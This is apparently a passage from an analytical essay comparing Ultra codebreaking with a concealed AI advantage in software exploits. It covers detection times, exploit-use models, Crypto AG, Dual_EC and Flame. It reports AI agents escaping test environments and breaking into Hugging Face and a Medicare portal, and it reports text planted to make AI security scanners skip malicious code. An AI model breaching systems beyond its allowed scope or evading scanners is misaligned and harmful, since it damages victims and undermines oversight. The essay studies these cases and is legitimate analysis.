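They also cite 17 months for Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. To stay hidden, the worm sped up some centrifuges in short bursts, kept the control panel from showing the change, and erased itself when it had finished. By contrast, an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which Axelrod and Iliev attribute to Iran, was meant to destroy data and spread to 30,000 workstations. The company noticed it promptly and finished cleaning up within four days.

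Newer figures instead measure how long an intruder spends in one victim's network before anyone notices. In the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Mandiant (2026) attributes the overall increase largely to intruders who stayed unnoticed for long periods, often on edge devices. In 2025, 52% of victims found the first evidence internally, up from 43% in 2024. The rest heard from an outsider, such as the police, a security company or a criminal demanding money.

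Mandiant can count only the intrusions that somebody noticed, so its figures are a poor guide to how many spies stay hidden. They also cover all kinds of intrusion, only 32% of which began with an exploit. Taken at face value, the figures look bad for anyone hoping to stay hidden in one network for five years. That is about 15 periods of 122 days, and if half of the remaining spies were discovered in each period, only about one in 32,000 would last that long.

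### The attacks that nobody counts

Suppose spies break into 100 networks on 1 January, and the victims discover 10% of the remaining intrusions each year. By the end of December, they have found ten intrusions, which went undetected for about six months on average. Someone who knew only about those ten would put the average time to detection at six months. The average for all 100 would be about nine and a half years.

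Ablon and Bogart could correct for this problem when they studied BUSBY's exploits, because the group's records included the exploits that were still secret. Nobody has a similar list of the intrusions that victims have missed.

Counts of zero-days have the same weakness. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (2026), by Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group, counts 90 in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. It defines a zero-day as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. All 90 had patches by the time of the report. A flaw that a spy agency used throughout 2025 without anyone noticing would not be in the count.

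Charrier and colleagues say that their data cover only detected and disclosed cases. They counted 14 zero-days in edge devices and think the true number was probably higher, because those devices are hard to monitor. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total, a historic low. They put this down partly to better browser security, but also think that attackers have become better at hiding. They attributed five zero-days to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025. North Korea's hackers may have used fewer or avoided getting caught.

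Criminals are easier to count than spies because many of them eventually contact their victims. In 2025, attackers exploited one or two previously unknown flaws in Oracle's business software from 9 August at the latest, and perhaps from 10 July. In late September, executives at many companies received emails claiming that somebody had stolen their data. A company that had missed the break-in would have learned of it then. A spy agency would not have sent the email, and might have gone on collecting documents.

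The available detection times therefore probably understate how long a careful state can stay hidden, but they don't tell us by how much.

### The first known zero-day exploit made with AI

On 11 May 2026, Google announced that it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit it believed they had developed with AI, the first such case it had found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a short Python program that attacked a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. The program bypassed the tool's two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, but the attackers still needed a valid username and password.

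Several criminal groups had planned to use the exploit against many targets at once. Google discovered the flaw while analysing exploits linked to their campaign and told the tool's maker, which patched it. Google thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors in setting up the exploit probably also interfered with its use.

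Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped, because the program was full of explanatory notes, like a textbook example, and included a severity score that the model had apparently made up. This is reasonable evidence about that program, but a more careful attacker could have deleted the notes in minutes. This is the first case Google recognised, and earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

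The type of flaw also affects how easily an attack is detected. The tool's developer had mistakenly written an exception that treated certain requests as trusted. Google says language models are good at finding such logic errors, which older automated tools tend to miss because nothing crashes. For the same reason, an attacker who exploits one may leave no crash report, and the log may contain only what looks like a normal login. If AI finds many flaws of this kind, its exploits could be harder to notice than exploits of the memory errors that attackers have traditionally relied on.

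### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In mid-2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into two organisations within a month of each other. These were Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance system.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
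| Break-in | July 2026 | 19 June 2026, Sydney time |
| Scale | More than 17,000 recorded events | A brief intrusion into one portal |
| Who noticed first | The victim | OpenAI, in its own records |
| When the victim knew | Within days | 84 days later |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processed datasets. It then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face was using a language model to sort its security alerts, and its staff found the break-in from a combination of signals. They published an account on 16 July, the same week they detected it.

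They did not yet know whose agents had attacked them. OpenAI acknowledged later in July that the agents were its own. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had earlier missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and getting out of their test environments.

In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then turned to the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on documents tabled in parliament in November, including an email in which OpenAI explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server, and nobody at the agency noticed.

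OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. It waited until 10 September to email an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Staff there saw the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. They also checked their logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described, but they started looking only after OpenAI told them about the incident.

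Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the email.

The difference in outcome has several possible causes. The agents at Hugging Face did far more, and did so inside a technology company with automated monitoring. The Medicare intruder was only briefly in a portal that held statistics and no patient records, which the agency had less reason to watch closely. A defence ministry would probably guard its networks better. But if a fairly simple intrusion can go unnoticed for 12 weeks in a government system, a careful one could go unnoticed for much longer in a similar system.

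Neither case was a deliberate, concealed campaign. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents at Hugging Face were looking for answers to help them pass a test of their hacking skills. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the inquiry the breaches there were accidental. A state using a secret lead would try harder to avoid leaving traces and would not write to the victim afterwards.

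OpenAI's later precautions don't help victims of such a state either. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in. The warning came quickly because the attacker was watching its own agents and was willing to tell the victim.

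### Does AI help detection or stealth more?

AI helps defenders mainly by reading more records than people can. Suppose a network produces a million log entries a day, and ten of them come from an intruder. A detector that catches 90% of the intruder's entries but flags 0.1% of the normal ones will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which nine are real. Staff would soon stop checking the alarms. If an AI system cuts the false alarms to one in 100,000 normal entries, about 19 alarms remain, and nearly half are real.

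The intruder can respond by leaving fewer entries in the victim's logs. If better planning cuts these from ten a day to one, the same AI system raises about 11 alarms a day, and on average only 8% of them are real. A strong model can help by testing an exploit on a private copy of the software until it works reliably, so that the failed attempts never appear in the victim's logs.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to disguise their code. Google found that LONGSTREAM, a program used against Ukrainian organisations, contained large amounts of harmless, AI-generated filler, including 32 separate checks of whether daylight saving time was in force. The disguise in a similar program, CANFAIL, partly backfired because the model had left comments marking the blocks of code that did nothing. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, September 2026) describes a group that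 hid text in its code to make AI security scanners fail or skip the malicious part. It also reports a campaign that used AI to go from breaking into a cloud system to stealing passwords on a large scale in under six hours. Detection within two weeks is far too late to stop such theft, though it could still expose the flaw.

A victim that keeps its logs can search them again whenever a better model comes out, so someone hiding an AI lead has to worry about future detectors as well as present ones. Germany had no such record of British listening to search. The victim loses this advantage if it deletes its logs after 90 days, and searching a large archive is expensive. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day, and using about 7,000 specialised processors, to review around 50 petabytes of its own data for similar incidents.

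It is still uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall. Mandiant's figures are for 2025, before Mythos, and Kutscher says the vast majority of successful intrusions that year still came from basic human and organisational failures. The figures therefore provide little evidence about an attacker with a much stronger model. A direct test would have one strong model attack a realistic network while another monitored it, and would count both the alarms and the successful break-ins.

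Some useful evidence may already exist. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It looked for those incidents in its own records, so its list can include victims who noticed nothing. The share of organisations that knew before OpenAI told them would give a detection rate largely free of the selection problem, but only for accidental intrusions.

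## Does acting on the advantage give it away?

Most of the danger to Ultra came from what commanders did with it. Reading a convoy's sailing orders did not alert the Germans, but sinking the convoy could, so Britain and the United States wrote detailed rules for how commanders could use the intelligence.

The risk of exposure starts earlier with an exploit than with codebreaking, because a spy has to run code on the victim's computer before there is any information to act on. Acting on that information then adds a second risk, which the Allies learned to manage.

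### Rules and cover stories

The U.S. War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944), which Britain had agreed to for the Pacific and Asia, required commanders to disguise any action based on Ultra so that the enemy could not trace it to the source. Before attacking a ship or position that Ultra had revealed, they had to send reconnaissance or arrange some other cover. A "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify any risk of exposing the source. Officers briefing pilots could mention only details that air reconnaissance or a similar source might have supplied, because the enemy might capture and question a pilot. Orders to lower units could never give the exact time or place of an enemy operation.

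The rules were strict because a loss in one place would have spread to others. The regulations warned that a suspicious enemy would make changes that cost the Allies their knowledge of his operations "on all fronts".

*US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT* describes several ways the British and Americans disguised intelligence from decrypts. It is a study by USCIB, the board that oversaw American communications intelligence after the war. Early in the war, the British passed off their best decrypts as reports from secret agents. A British liaison officer recalled that some readers guessed the truth, while others threw the reports away as the product of "untrustworthy scoundrels". In the Atlantic, the US Navy told its commanders at sea that the positions of German submarines were estimates from direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on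 its signal. In the Pacific, it put American slang into messages to its own submarines to hide the source of the information.

A US Army report in the NSA's records gives examples from Europe. One morning a decrypt revealed a large group of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The Americans sent a reconnaissance pilot, who reported the vehicles, and fighter-bombers attacked. By evening the Americans claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles. In March 1945, another decrypt showed that two factories were making all the medium howitzer ammunition for German forces in the west. American bombers destroyed both within hours, and also bombed at least two similar targets nearby as cover.

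Commanders did not always follow the rules. The officers who handled Ultra at American headquarters thought perfect security was impossible, and found that a commander responsible for winning a battle was sometimes strongly tempted to use Ultra without cover. According to one often-repeated story, the British once had no time to arrange a reconnaissance flight, so they sank a convoy from Naples without one and then radioed congratulations to a spy who did not exist.

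Too much caution also did harm. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States was reading Japanese diplomatic messages. The congressional inquiry into the attack concluded that officials had guarded this secret so closely that many policymakers in Washington never saw the most relevant information.

Much of Ultra's value involved no action the enemy could see. At Brest, for example, the US Ninth Army learned from Ultra that estimates from other sources had put the German garrison's strength 50% too low. The Army report concluded that Ultra was worth more as a guide to which other reports to believe than as a separate source of operational information. Using Ultra to judge other reports gave very little away to the enemy.

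### Cape Matapan, 1941

In late March 1941, Bletchley decrypted Italian naval messages showing that a major operation was about to begin in the eastern Mediterranean, where British convoys were carrying troops to Greece. Admiral Andrew Cunningham, who commanded the British fleet at Alexandria, wanted to surprise the Italians without revealing how he knew of their plans.

On 27 March he sent a flying boat to search where he expected the Italian ships to be. It found some of them, and they saw it, as he had intended. That afternoon he went ashore with an overnight bag to play golf, in view of the Japanese consul, whom he suspected of reporting on the fleet. After dark he returned to his flagship and sailed.

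Over the next two days, the British sank three heavy cruisers and two destroyers off Cape Matapan, in southern Greece. More than 2,300 Italian sailors died. The British lost one aircraft and its crew of three.

The flying boat gave the Italians an ordinary explanation for the fleet's arrival. Cunningham also needed the flying boat to search, because the decrypts had not shown exactly where the Italian ships would be. He relied heavily on aircraft and radar to find them during the battle, so the cover story was partly true.

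### Why German inquiries blamed other causes

An investigator looking into a loss compares possible explanations, and a cover story makes one of the innocent ones more likely. Suppose a German officer thinks there is a 5% chance that the British have broken Enigma, and then the navy loses five supply ships. If each loss is twice as likely with a broken cipher as with a secure one, the odds that Enigma is broken become

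(0.05/0.95) × 2⁵ ≈ 1.68

or a probability of 63%. If a British aircraft had appeared before each loss, the losses would be less surprising with a secure cipher. If each were then only 1.2 times as likely with a broken one, the odds would be

(0.05/0.95) × 1.2⁵ ≈ 0.13

or a probability of 12%. The second officer has lost the same number of ships and has much less reason to replace the machine.

German investigators had many possible explanations for Allied success other than codebreaking, including aircraft, spies, radar and direction finding. USCIB says the success of the American campaign against submarines led the enemy to conclude that the Allies had new or much better long-range detection devices. Most of the US Navy also credited direction finding. In 1943 a captured British airman said that aircraft could follow signals given off by German submarines' radar-warning receivers, and the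 German navy came to suspect that this was true. These explanations were reasonable because Allied radar and direction finding were improving.

A more direct test would have been to send a false message ordering ships to an empty stretch of sea and see whether the British turned up. Network defenders can run a similar test by setting up a decoy machine that no honest user has a reason to touch. If somebody breaks into a fully updated decoy, the defenders may capture an unknown exploit. The attacker would have no cover story for that exploit comparable to the reconnaissance flights the British could use to explain how they had found a ship.

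### Spying and sabotage with the same flaw

A state that steals documents through a software flaw can disguise how it uses them, much as the Allies disguised their use of decrypted messages. A negotiator who has secretly read the other side's instructions may just seem good at bargaining. Sabotage is harder to hide, because the victim has to work out why a machine broke. The designers of Stuxnet tried to make the damage to Iran's centrifuges look like mechanical trouble.

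Using one tool for both spying and attack could also expose the spying. *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) considers an American tool that spies secretly on one target and attacks another in a military operation that the United States acknowledges. The acknowledgement could lead the first target to discover that the tool had been used against it too.

### When is an exploit worth using?

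Using an exploit can mean losing it, so its holder has to decide what is important enough to justify that risk. Waiting is also risky, because someone else may find the flaw in the meantime. Martin Libicki, a writer on cyber conflict, thought states would save exploits for when they needed them most. Andrew Krepinevich, a defence analyst, thought states might use them early, before the exploits stopped working.

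The model that Axelrod and Iliev published in 2014 shows when each could be right. It describes a "resource", which can be one exploit or a combination of exploits and other means of getting into a particular target. In each period, perhaps a year, the holder sees how much is at stake and decides whether to use it. The model has these quantities:

- *S*, **stealth**, is the chance that the resource still works in the next period if the holder uses it now.
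- *P*, **persistence**, is the chance that it still works in the next period if the holder does not use it now.
- *w*, the **discount rate**, is the present value of one unit of gain in the next period. At 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today.
- *s* stands for the current **stakes**, which vary unpredictably from one period to the next.
- *T*, the **threshold**, is the lowest stakes at which the holder will use the resource.
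- *G*(*T*) is the **average gain** from a use when the holder follows that threshold.
- *V* is the resource's total expected value, including future uses.

If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains *G*(*T*) now and keeps the resource with probability *S*. If they don't, the holder gains nothing now and keeps it with probability *P*. This gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

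and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die. Each year's stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, with *w* = 0.9 and *P* = 0.8. If stealth is also 0.8, using the resource adds no risk, so the holder should use it every year. The average roll is 3.5, and the value is

*V* = 3.5 / (1 − 0.72) = 12.5

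If stealth is only 0.1, the best policy is to wait for a roll of 3 or more. That happens two-thirds of the time, with an average gain of 4.5:

*V* = (2/3 × 4.5) / (0.28 + 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.7) = 3 / 0.70 ≈ 4.29

The table gives the value at each threshold for three levels of stealth, with the best policy in bold.

| Use on a roll of | *S* = 0.1 | *S* = 0.5 | *S* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 3.85 | 6.36 | **12.50** |
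| 2 or more | 4.14 | **6.60** | 11.90 |
| 3 or more | **4.29** | 6.52 | 10.71 |
| 4 or more | 4.20 | 6.02 | 8.93 |
| 5 or more | 3.74 | 4.95 | 6.55 |
| 6 only | 2.60 | 3.08 | 3.57 |

The expected loss of future value from a single use also explains the threshold. At a stealth of 0.1, using the resource lowers its chance of surviving the year from 80% to 10%. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.7 × 4.29 ≈ 2.7, so using the resource is worthwhile for a gain of 3 but not for a gain of 1 or 2.

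The holder should be more patient if a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six rolls with payoffs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With a stealth of 0.1, the best policy is to wait for 16 or 32, but the holder has a 29% chance of losing the resource before either comes up. They also warn defenders not to judge their own weaknesses by what they see in quiet times, since an attacker may be saving its best resources for a crisis.

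Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more searching for flaws would lower persistence and lead holders to use their exploits sooner. Rough pre-AI values would be 0.87 for persistence (*P*), from RAND's mean exploit life of 6.9 years, and 0.31 for stealth (*S*), if a zero-day attack lasts 312 days on average. With the ordinary die, the holder should wait for a roll of at least 3. If rivals with strong models reduced these values to 0.4 and 0.15, the holder should use the exploit on any roll. Better searching by rivals would then make a lead more fragile than a cipher break, both by exposing some flaws directly and by pushing the holder to use others while they still work.

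Stuxnet fits this part of the model. It relied on four zero-days. If each had the 13.5% yearly risk of exposure implied by RAND's data, the chance that all four would stay secret for a year was 56%. Its makers also had a deadline, since delaying Iran's programme would be worth much less once Iran could build a bomb.

### Does Ultra fit the model?

In the model, stealth is a fixed property of the resource, but Ultra's stealth depended on how the Allies used it. Reading a message added almost no risk of exposing Ultra. Bombing the vehicles near Marburg would have been much riskier without a reconnaissance flight first. In the dice example, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.7 would more than double the value, from 4.29 to 9.46, so a commander could justify putting a lot of effort into cover stories.

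The risk of exposure also depended on how many interceptions had come before. A German officer might dismiss one British interception as luck, but not ten in a row. The model assumes the same chance of exposure for the tenth use as for the first.

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that the stakes are too vaguely defined to be useful, and that politicians tend to regard every situation as high-stakes. They also argue that tomorrow's stakes depend on today's, whereas the model draws them afresh each time. Their most important objection is that the model leaves out losses after discovery, such as the damage to US-German relations after the Germans discovered the alleged American bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone.

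Their model subtracts such losses from the gains. If gains and losses are constant or change at a steady rate, the model implies that the holder should either use the weapon at once or never use it. For Stuxnet they assume a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8, which would mean the worm was four times as likely to survive the year if its makers used it as if they didn't. That makes little sense, because using an exploit doesn't stop other people from finding the flaw. Their point about losses still stands, and it matters most when one discovery could lead the victim to a larger secret.

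### What does a detected exploit reveal?

A victim who detects an attack may learn any of four things.

| What the victim learns | What the holder may lose | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Access through that flaw | Who used it, and what other flaws they have |
| The tool | Every copy that other victims can now search for | How the tool got in |
| The attacker | Deniability, and perhaps good relations | The flaw, and the attacker's other operations |
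| The general lead | The rival's belief that its ordinary precautions are enough | Which flaws the holder has |

A victim can learn the first three without learning the fourth. The Germans who discovered that Merkel's phone was bugged blamed the United States, but they did not learn how many flaws American agencies knew about that others did not. The criminals' exploit that Google caught in May 2026 revealed a flaw and showed signs of having been written with an AI model's help, but it did not suggest that the criminals could find flaws nobody else could.

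In one respect, a hidden AI lead is more durable than a cipher break, because its holder can lose the use of many individual flaws without revealing the lead itself. A software maker can fix a flaw and still believe that the attacker was lucky or bought the exploit from a dealer, whereas an enemy who learned that Britain could read Enigma would have learned the most important part of the secret.

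The holder could still lose that secret if victims found many unrelated zero-days in a short time. Google counted 90 in 2025, or 7.5 a month. If detections were independent and the average stayed the same, about one month in seven would have 11 or more, and about one month a century would have 18 or more. Attacks that added three or four detections to an average month would probably attract little notice, but attacks that added ten would stand out.

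Real detections are not independent, because one attack can use a chain of flaws and one investigation can uncover several attacks. The Stuxnet worm used four zero-days, which was unusual enough for investigators to suspect a government. But they did not need to assume that the government had a new way of finding flaws, since a well-funded team could have found or bought four. A stronger sign of a new method would be many hard-to-find flaws in unrelated products, all used within weeks of each other.

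Victims would also have to share what they find. If 15 companies each find one zero-day and tell nobody, none of them sees the pattern. Software makers and large security firms are better placed to see it because they receive reports from many victims.

Public AI models now make a secret lead somewhat easier to hide. A sudden run of zero-days in 2027 might look like the work of criminals using public models, just as radar seemed to explain the submarine losses. Investigators could test this by running every public model on the unpatched versions of the affected programs. If the models repeatedly missed the flaws, a stronger, unknown model would become a more likely explanation. The test would be less reliable with only one or two flaws, since human experts also find some that models miss.

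### When the victim copies the weapon

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a hacking group widely linked to Chinese intelligence, had used tools associated with the Equation Group, which is widely believed to be part of the NSA. Buckeye was using them by March 2016, against targets in Hong Kong and Belgium. The Shadow Brokers did not publish the Equation Group's tools until April 2017, so Buckeye must have got them some other way.

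Buckeye used its own program to exploit a Windows flaw that leaked Equation Group tools also exploited. It then installed a variant of DoublePulsar, an Equation Group backdoor, that differed from the leaked version. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely recorded an Equation Group attack as it crossed a network and built its own version from the recording. Symantec considered theft from a poorly protected server or a leak by an insider less likely.

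An exploit has to reach its target, and a skilled victim who records it may be able to reuse it against others, including the attacker's allies. AI will probably make this easier, since models can already work out exploits from patches and vague descriptions. Britain's passive interception of German messages didn't carry this risk, because Britain never sent anything to a German machine that the Germans could copy.

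The flaw remained useful for a time after it was copied. Microsoft patched it in March 2017, at least a year after Buckeye started using it. Until then, the Equation Group could still have used the flaw, though a rival now had it too.

We don't know what Buckeye learned from the tools. It could have inferred that the attacker was highly skilled, but two or three tools would have revealed little about the size of the collection they came from.

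### Why cyberweapons don't last

Hall and Rowe distinguish single-use weapons from perishable ones, which writers often confuse. A single-use weapon stops working because the victim fixes the flaw after an attack, while a perishable one gradually loses its usefulness even if nobody uses it. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the first has low stealth and the second has low persistence.

In *A Matter of Time*, the political scientist Smeets argues that cyberweapons differ from other weapons in how briefly they can do harm. How long one stays effective depends on the type of flaw it exploits, how the attacker gets access to the target, the payload (the part that does the damage or the spying), and who the attacker and defender are.

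Smeets concludes that the short lifespan of cyberweapons favours great powers, presumably because they have the resources to keep replacing the weapons they lose. That short lifespan may also help explain why states have used cyberweapons less often than spying tools.

Hall and Rowe reply that a detected weapon can often still be used again, because a repair takes time and many owners are slow to install it. After the OpenSSL project patched Heartbleed in April 2014, about half of the 600,000 websites at risk were still unpatched two months later. Nearly three years after the patch, a search found 199,594 devices still vulnerable.

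The Shadow Brokers also published EternalBlue, another Windows exploit, after Microsoft had released a patch for it in March 2017. The WannaCry attack still used it to spread widely in May, and a July scan of 80 million internet addresses found 50,000 vulnerable systems. Conficker, a worm that exploited a Windows flaw patched in 2008, was still infecting machines about a decade later.

This helps an attacker who will take any victim more than one who wants to get into a particular ministry. In the July scan, only one address in 1,600 belonged to a vulnerable system. Hall and Rowe accept that military planners can't count on an opponent's neglect, and conclude that reusable weapons will always be difficult to build.

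Hall and Rowe suggest that a detected intruder could also use its foothold to install something different before the victim removes it. Staying is risky because the victim already knows about the intruder and may be watching.

### What if the holder has plenty of spares?

In Axelrod and Iliev's model, a holder who loses a resource loses all its future value. That is close to Britain's position with Enigma. A party with a strong flaw-finding model might replace a lost flaw in a few days, in which case it would lose only what it spent on finding another and any opportunities it missed meanwhile.

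In the dice example with a stealth of 0.1, each use of an irreplaceable exploit lowers expected future value by about 2.7. If the holder could instead buy a replacement next year for 0.5, each use would lower it by only 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.3, so even a roll of 1 would be worth taking. A holder with plenty of spares therefore has reason to attack more often and for smaller gains, and can be less careful about each attack.

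An AI lead is less help in replacing exploits when the target is unusual. A new flaw in a browser doesn't replace one in the control system of a particular power station, and the attacker may need months to study that system before it can use a new flaw there. Even with an excellent model, an attacker would have to save its exploits against such targets for serious occasions.

Frequent attacks also risk revealing the general lead, and a replacement flaw does not make it secret again. Suppose the lead is worth 100 and each attack has a 2.5% chance of making the rival realise that it exists. That raises the expected loss from each attack by 2.5, to about 2.8. The holder should then wait for an opportunity worth 3, as it would with an exploit it could not replace.

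## What do cases between codebreaking and hacking show?

Technology alone doesn't explain the differences between Ultra and an AI lead. If it did, broken ciphers would stay useful for years and hacking tools would soon be lost, but several cases from the past half-century that mix codebreaking with hacking don't consistently fit that pattern.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the firm in 1970, with help from a Liechtenstein law firm that hid their ownership. Greg Miller reported this in the Washington Post in 2020, using the two agencies' internal histories.

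The company's electronic machines produced a long stream of characters that looked random and combined it with the message. A receiver with the same machine and key produced the same stream and used it to recover the text. The NSA helped to design machines whose streams passed the usual statistical tests but were easier to work out than they looked. Friendly governments got secure models instead. The NSA's codebreakers still had to intercept and attack each message, but Miller writes that the rigging sometimes cut months of work to seconds.

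A customer who wanted better encryption usually bought Crypto's next model, which had a new weakness. Dönitz's fourth rotor shut Bletchley out for ten months, but Crypto's owners kept their access through upgrades because they designed them. The arrangement lasted about 48 years. West German intelligence sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

The company's own engineers were a constant danger, because they could find the weakness and repair it. In 1977 the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's messages. An engineer had fixed the Syrian machines without permission, and the company fired him. A mathematician hired the next year designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA could not break it. Managers stopped production after 50 machines with the new algorithm and sold those to banks.

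Customers became suspicious several times. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina suspected that its machines had failed, but it kept buying after Crypto sent an expert who blamed an old voice scrambler and called the main product unbreakable. In 1986 President Reagan spoke publicly about messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin, which alarmed other customers. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing of the secret, but after his release he told reporters about his suspicions. Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia suspended or cancelled contracts, while Iran soon resumed buying.

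None of these governments had proof, and new machines for every embassy would have been expensive. But the Soviet Union and China had distrusted the company from the start and never bought from it, so the method failed against the rivals that mattered most.

The closest AI equivalent would be a company that sells its rivals a model for finding flaws in their own software, but leaves some flaws out of the results. A careful customer could check by running another supplier's model on the same code. The main rivals would probably refuse to buy the model.

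### Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper's firewalls

Encryption software needs random numbers for its keys. A random-number generator keeps a secret number, called its state, and uses it to calculate an output and then a new state. Anyone who learns the state can predict all later outputs.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator that the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a curve, *P* and *Q*. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but it can't feasibly work back from the result to the number. Leaving out some details, a generator in state *s* calculates:

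output = *s* × *Q*

next state = *s* × *P*

Suppose whoever chose the points made sure that *P* = *d* × *Q* and kept the number *d* secret. Multiplying the output by *d* then gives

*d* × (*s* × *Q*) = *s* × *P*

which is the next state. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Without *d*, this shortcut doesn't work.

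Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft noted in 2007 that the standard's points could hide such a number. The NSA had promoted the generator, and documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 persuaded most cryptographers that the agency had planted a back door. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Juniper Networks had added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own *Q*. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz et al., 2016) reconstructs what happened next. In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced the company's *Q* with another. Juniper had meant to run the output through a second generator, which would have blocked the attack, but a programming error skipped that step. Anyone who knew the *d* for the new *Q* could therefore record and read a firewall's encrypted traffic. Juniper discovered the change in a code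 review and announced it in December 2015, more than three years after the intrusion. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that people involved in Juniper's investigation blamed a group linked to the Chinese government.

A back door that needs a secret number may not stay "nobody but us". The intruder at Juniper didn't have to discover anyone's secret number, because it could replace the original point, *Q*, with its own. Outsiders have never established whether the NSA knew *d*, the secret number for the original *Q*. If it did, the change would have shut the agency out while the firewalls went on working normally. Another codebreaker's success never threatened Bletchley in this way.

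The eavesdropping left no more trace than Bletchley's did, and nothing suggests that anyone exposed it by using the stolen messages. The altered code was easier to discover because Juniper shipped it to customers in its own software. Juniper could also remove it with a patch.

### Flame and the forged Microsoft certificate

Flame was a spying program that security researchers found on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries in May 2012. It spread within a network by pretending to be a Windows update. This required Microsoft's digital signature, which a computer checks before it installs an update.

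Software that signs files first reduces each file to a short fingerprint, using a procedure called a hash function, and then signs the fingerprint. MD5, an old hash function, produces 128-bit fingerprints. If two different files have the same fingerprint, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same fingerprint, one harmless and one that allowed them to sign software. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the harmless one, then copied the signature to the other.

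Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, had developed a way to recognise this kind of forgery from only one of the two files. He applied it to Flame's certificate and concluded that Flame's makers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. The forged certificate dated from 2010, so the method had stayed secret for about two years in which they could have used it.

Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates six days after researchers announced Flame. An emergency update was enough, so it didn't have to redesign a cipher or coordinate with customers. Outsiders had also come close to the same discovery. In 2008, Stevens and others forged a certificate with a related MD5 attack, using about 200 PlayStation consoles. Flame's makers therefore had a new technique but probably not much of a lead.

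In this case, codebreaking had the same weaknesses as an exploit. The makers had to put the forged certificate on their victims' networks, and once someone discovered the program, a specialist could recover the mathematics behind the forgery.

### Logjam and 1024-bit Diffie–Hellman

Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key in public works with remainders after division by a prime number. With the tiny prime 23 and a starting number of 5, two computers would use it like this:

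- One computer secretly picks 6 and sends the remainder of 5⁶, which is 8.
- The other secretly picks 15 and sends the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19.
- The first works out the remainder of 19⁶ and the second that of 8¹⁵. Both get 2, their shared secret.

The eavesdropper has seen 8 and 19 but needs 6 or 15. With a prime this small, anyone could list the remainders of all the powers of 5 once and use the list to look up every later exchange. Primes used in practice have hundreds of digits, which makes such a list impossible. Still, most of the work in the best known attack depends only on the prime, so one long calculation can be reused for every conversation that uses that prime.

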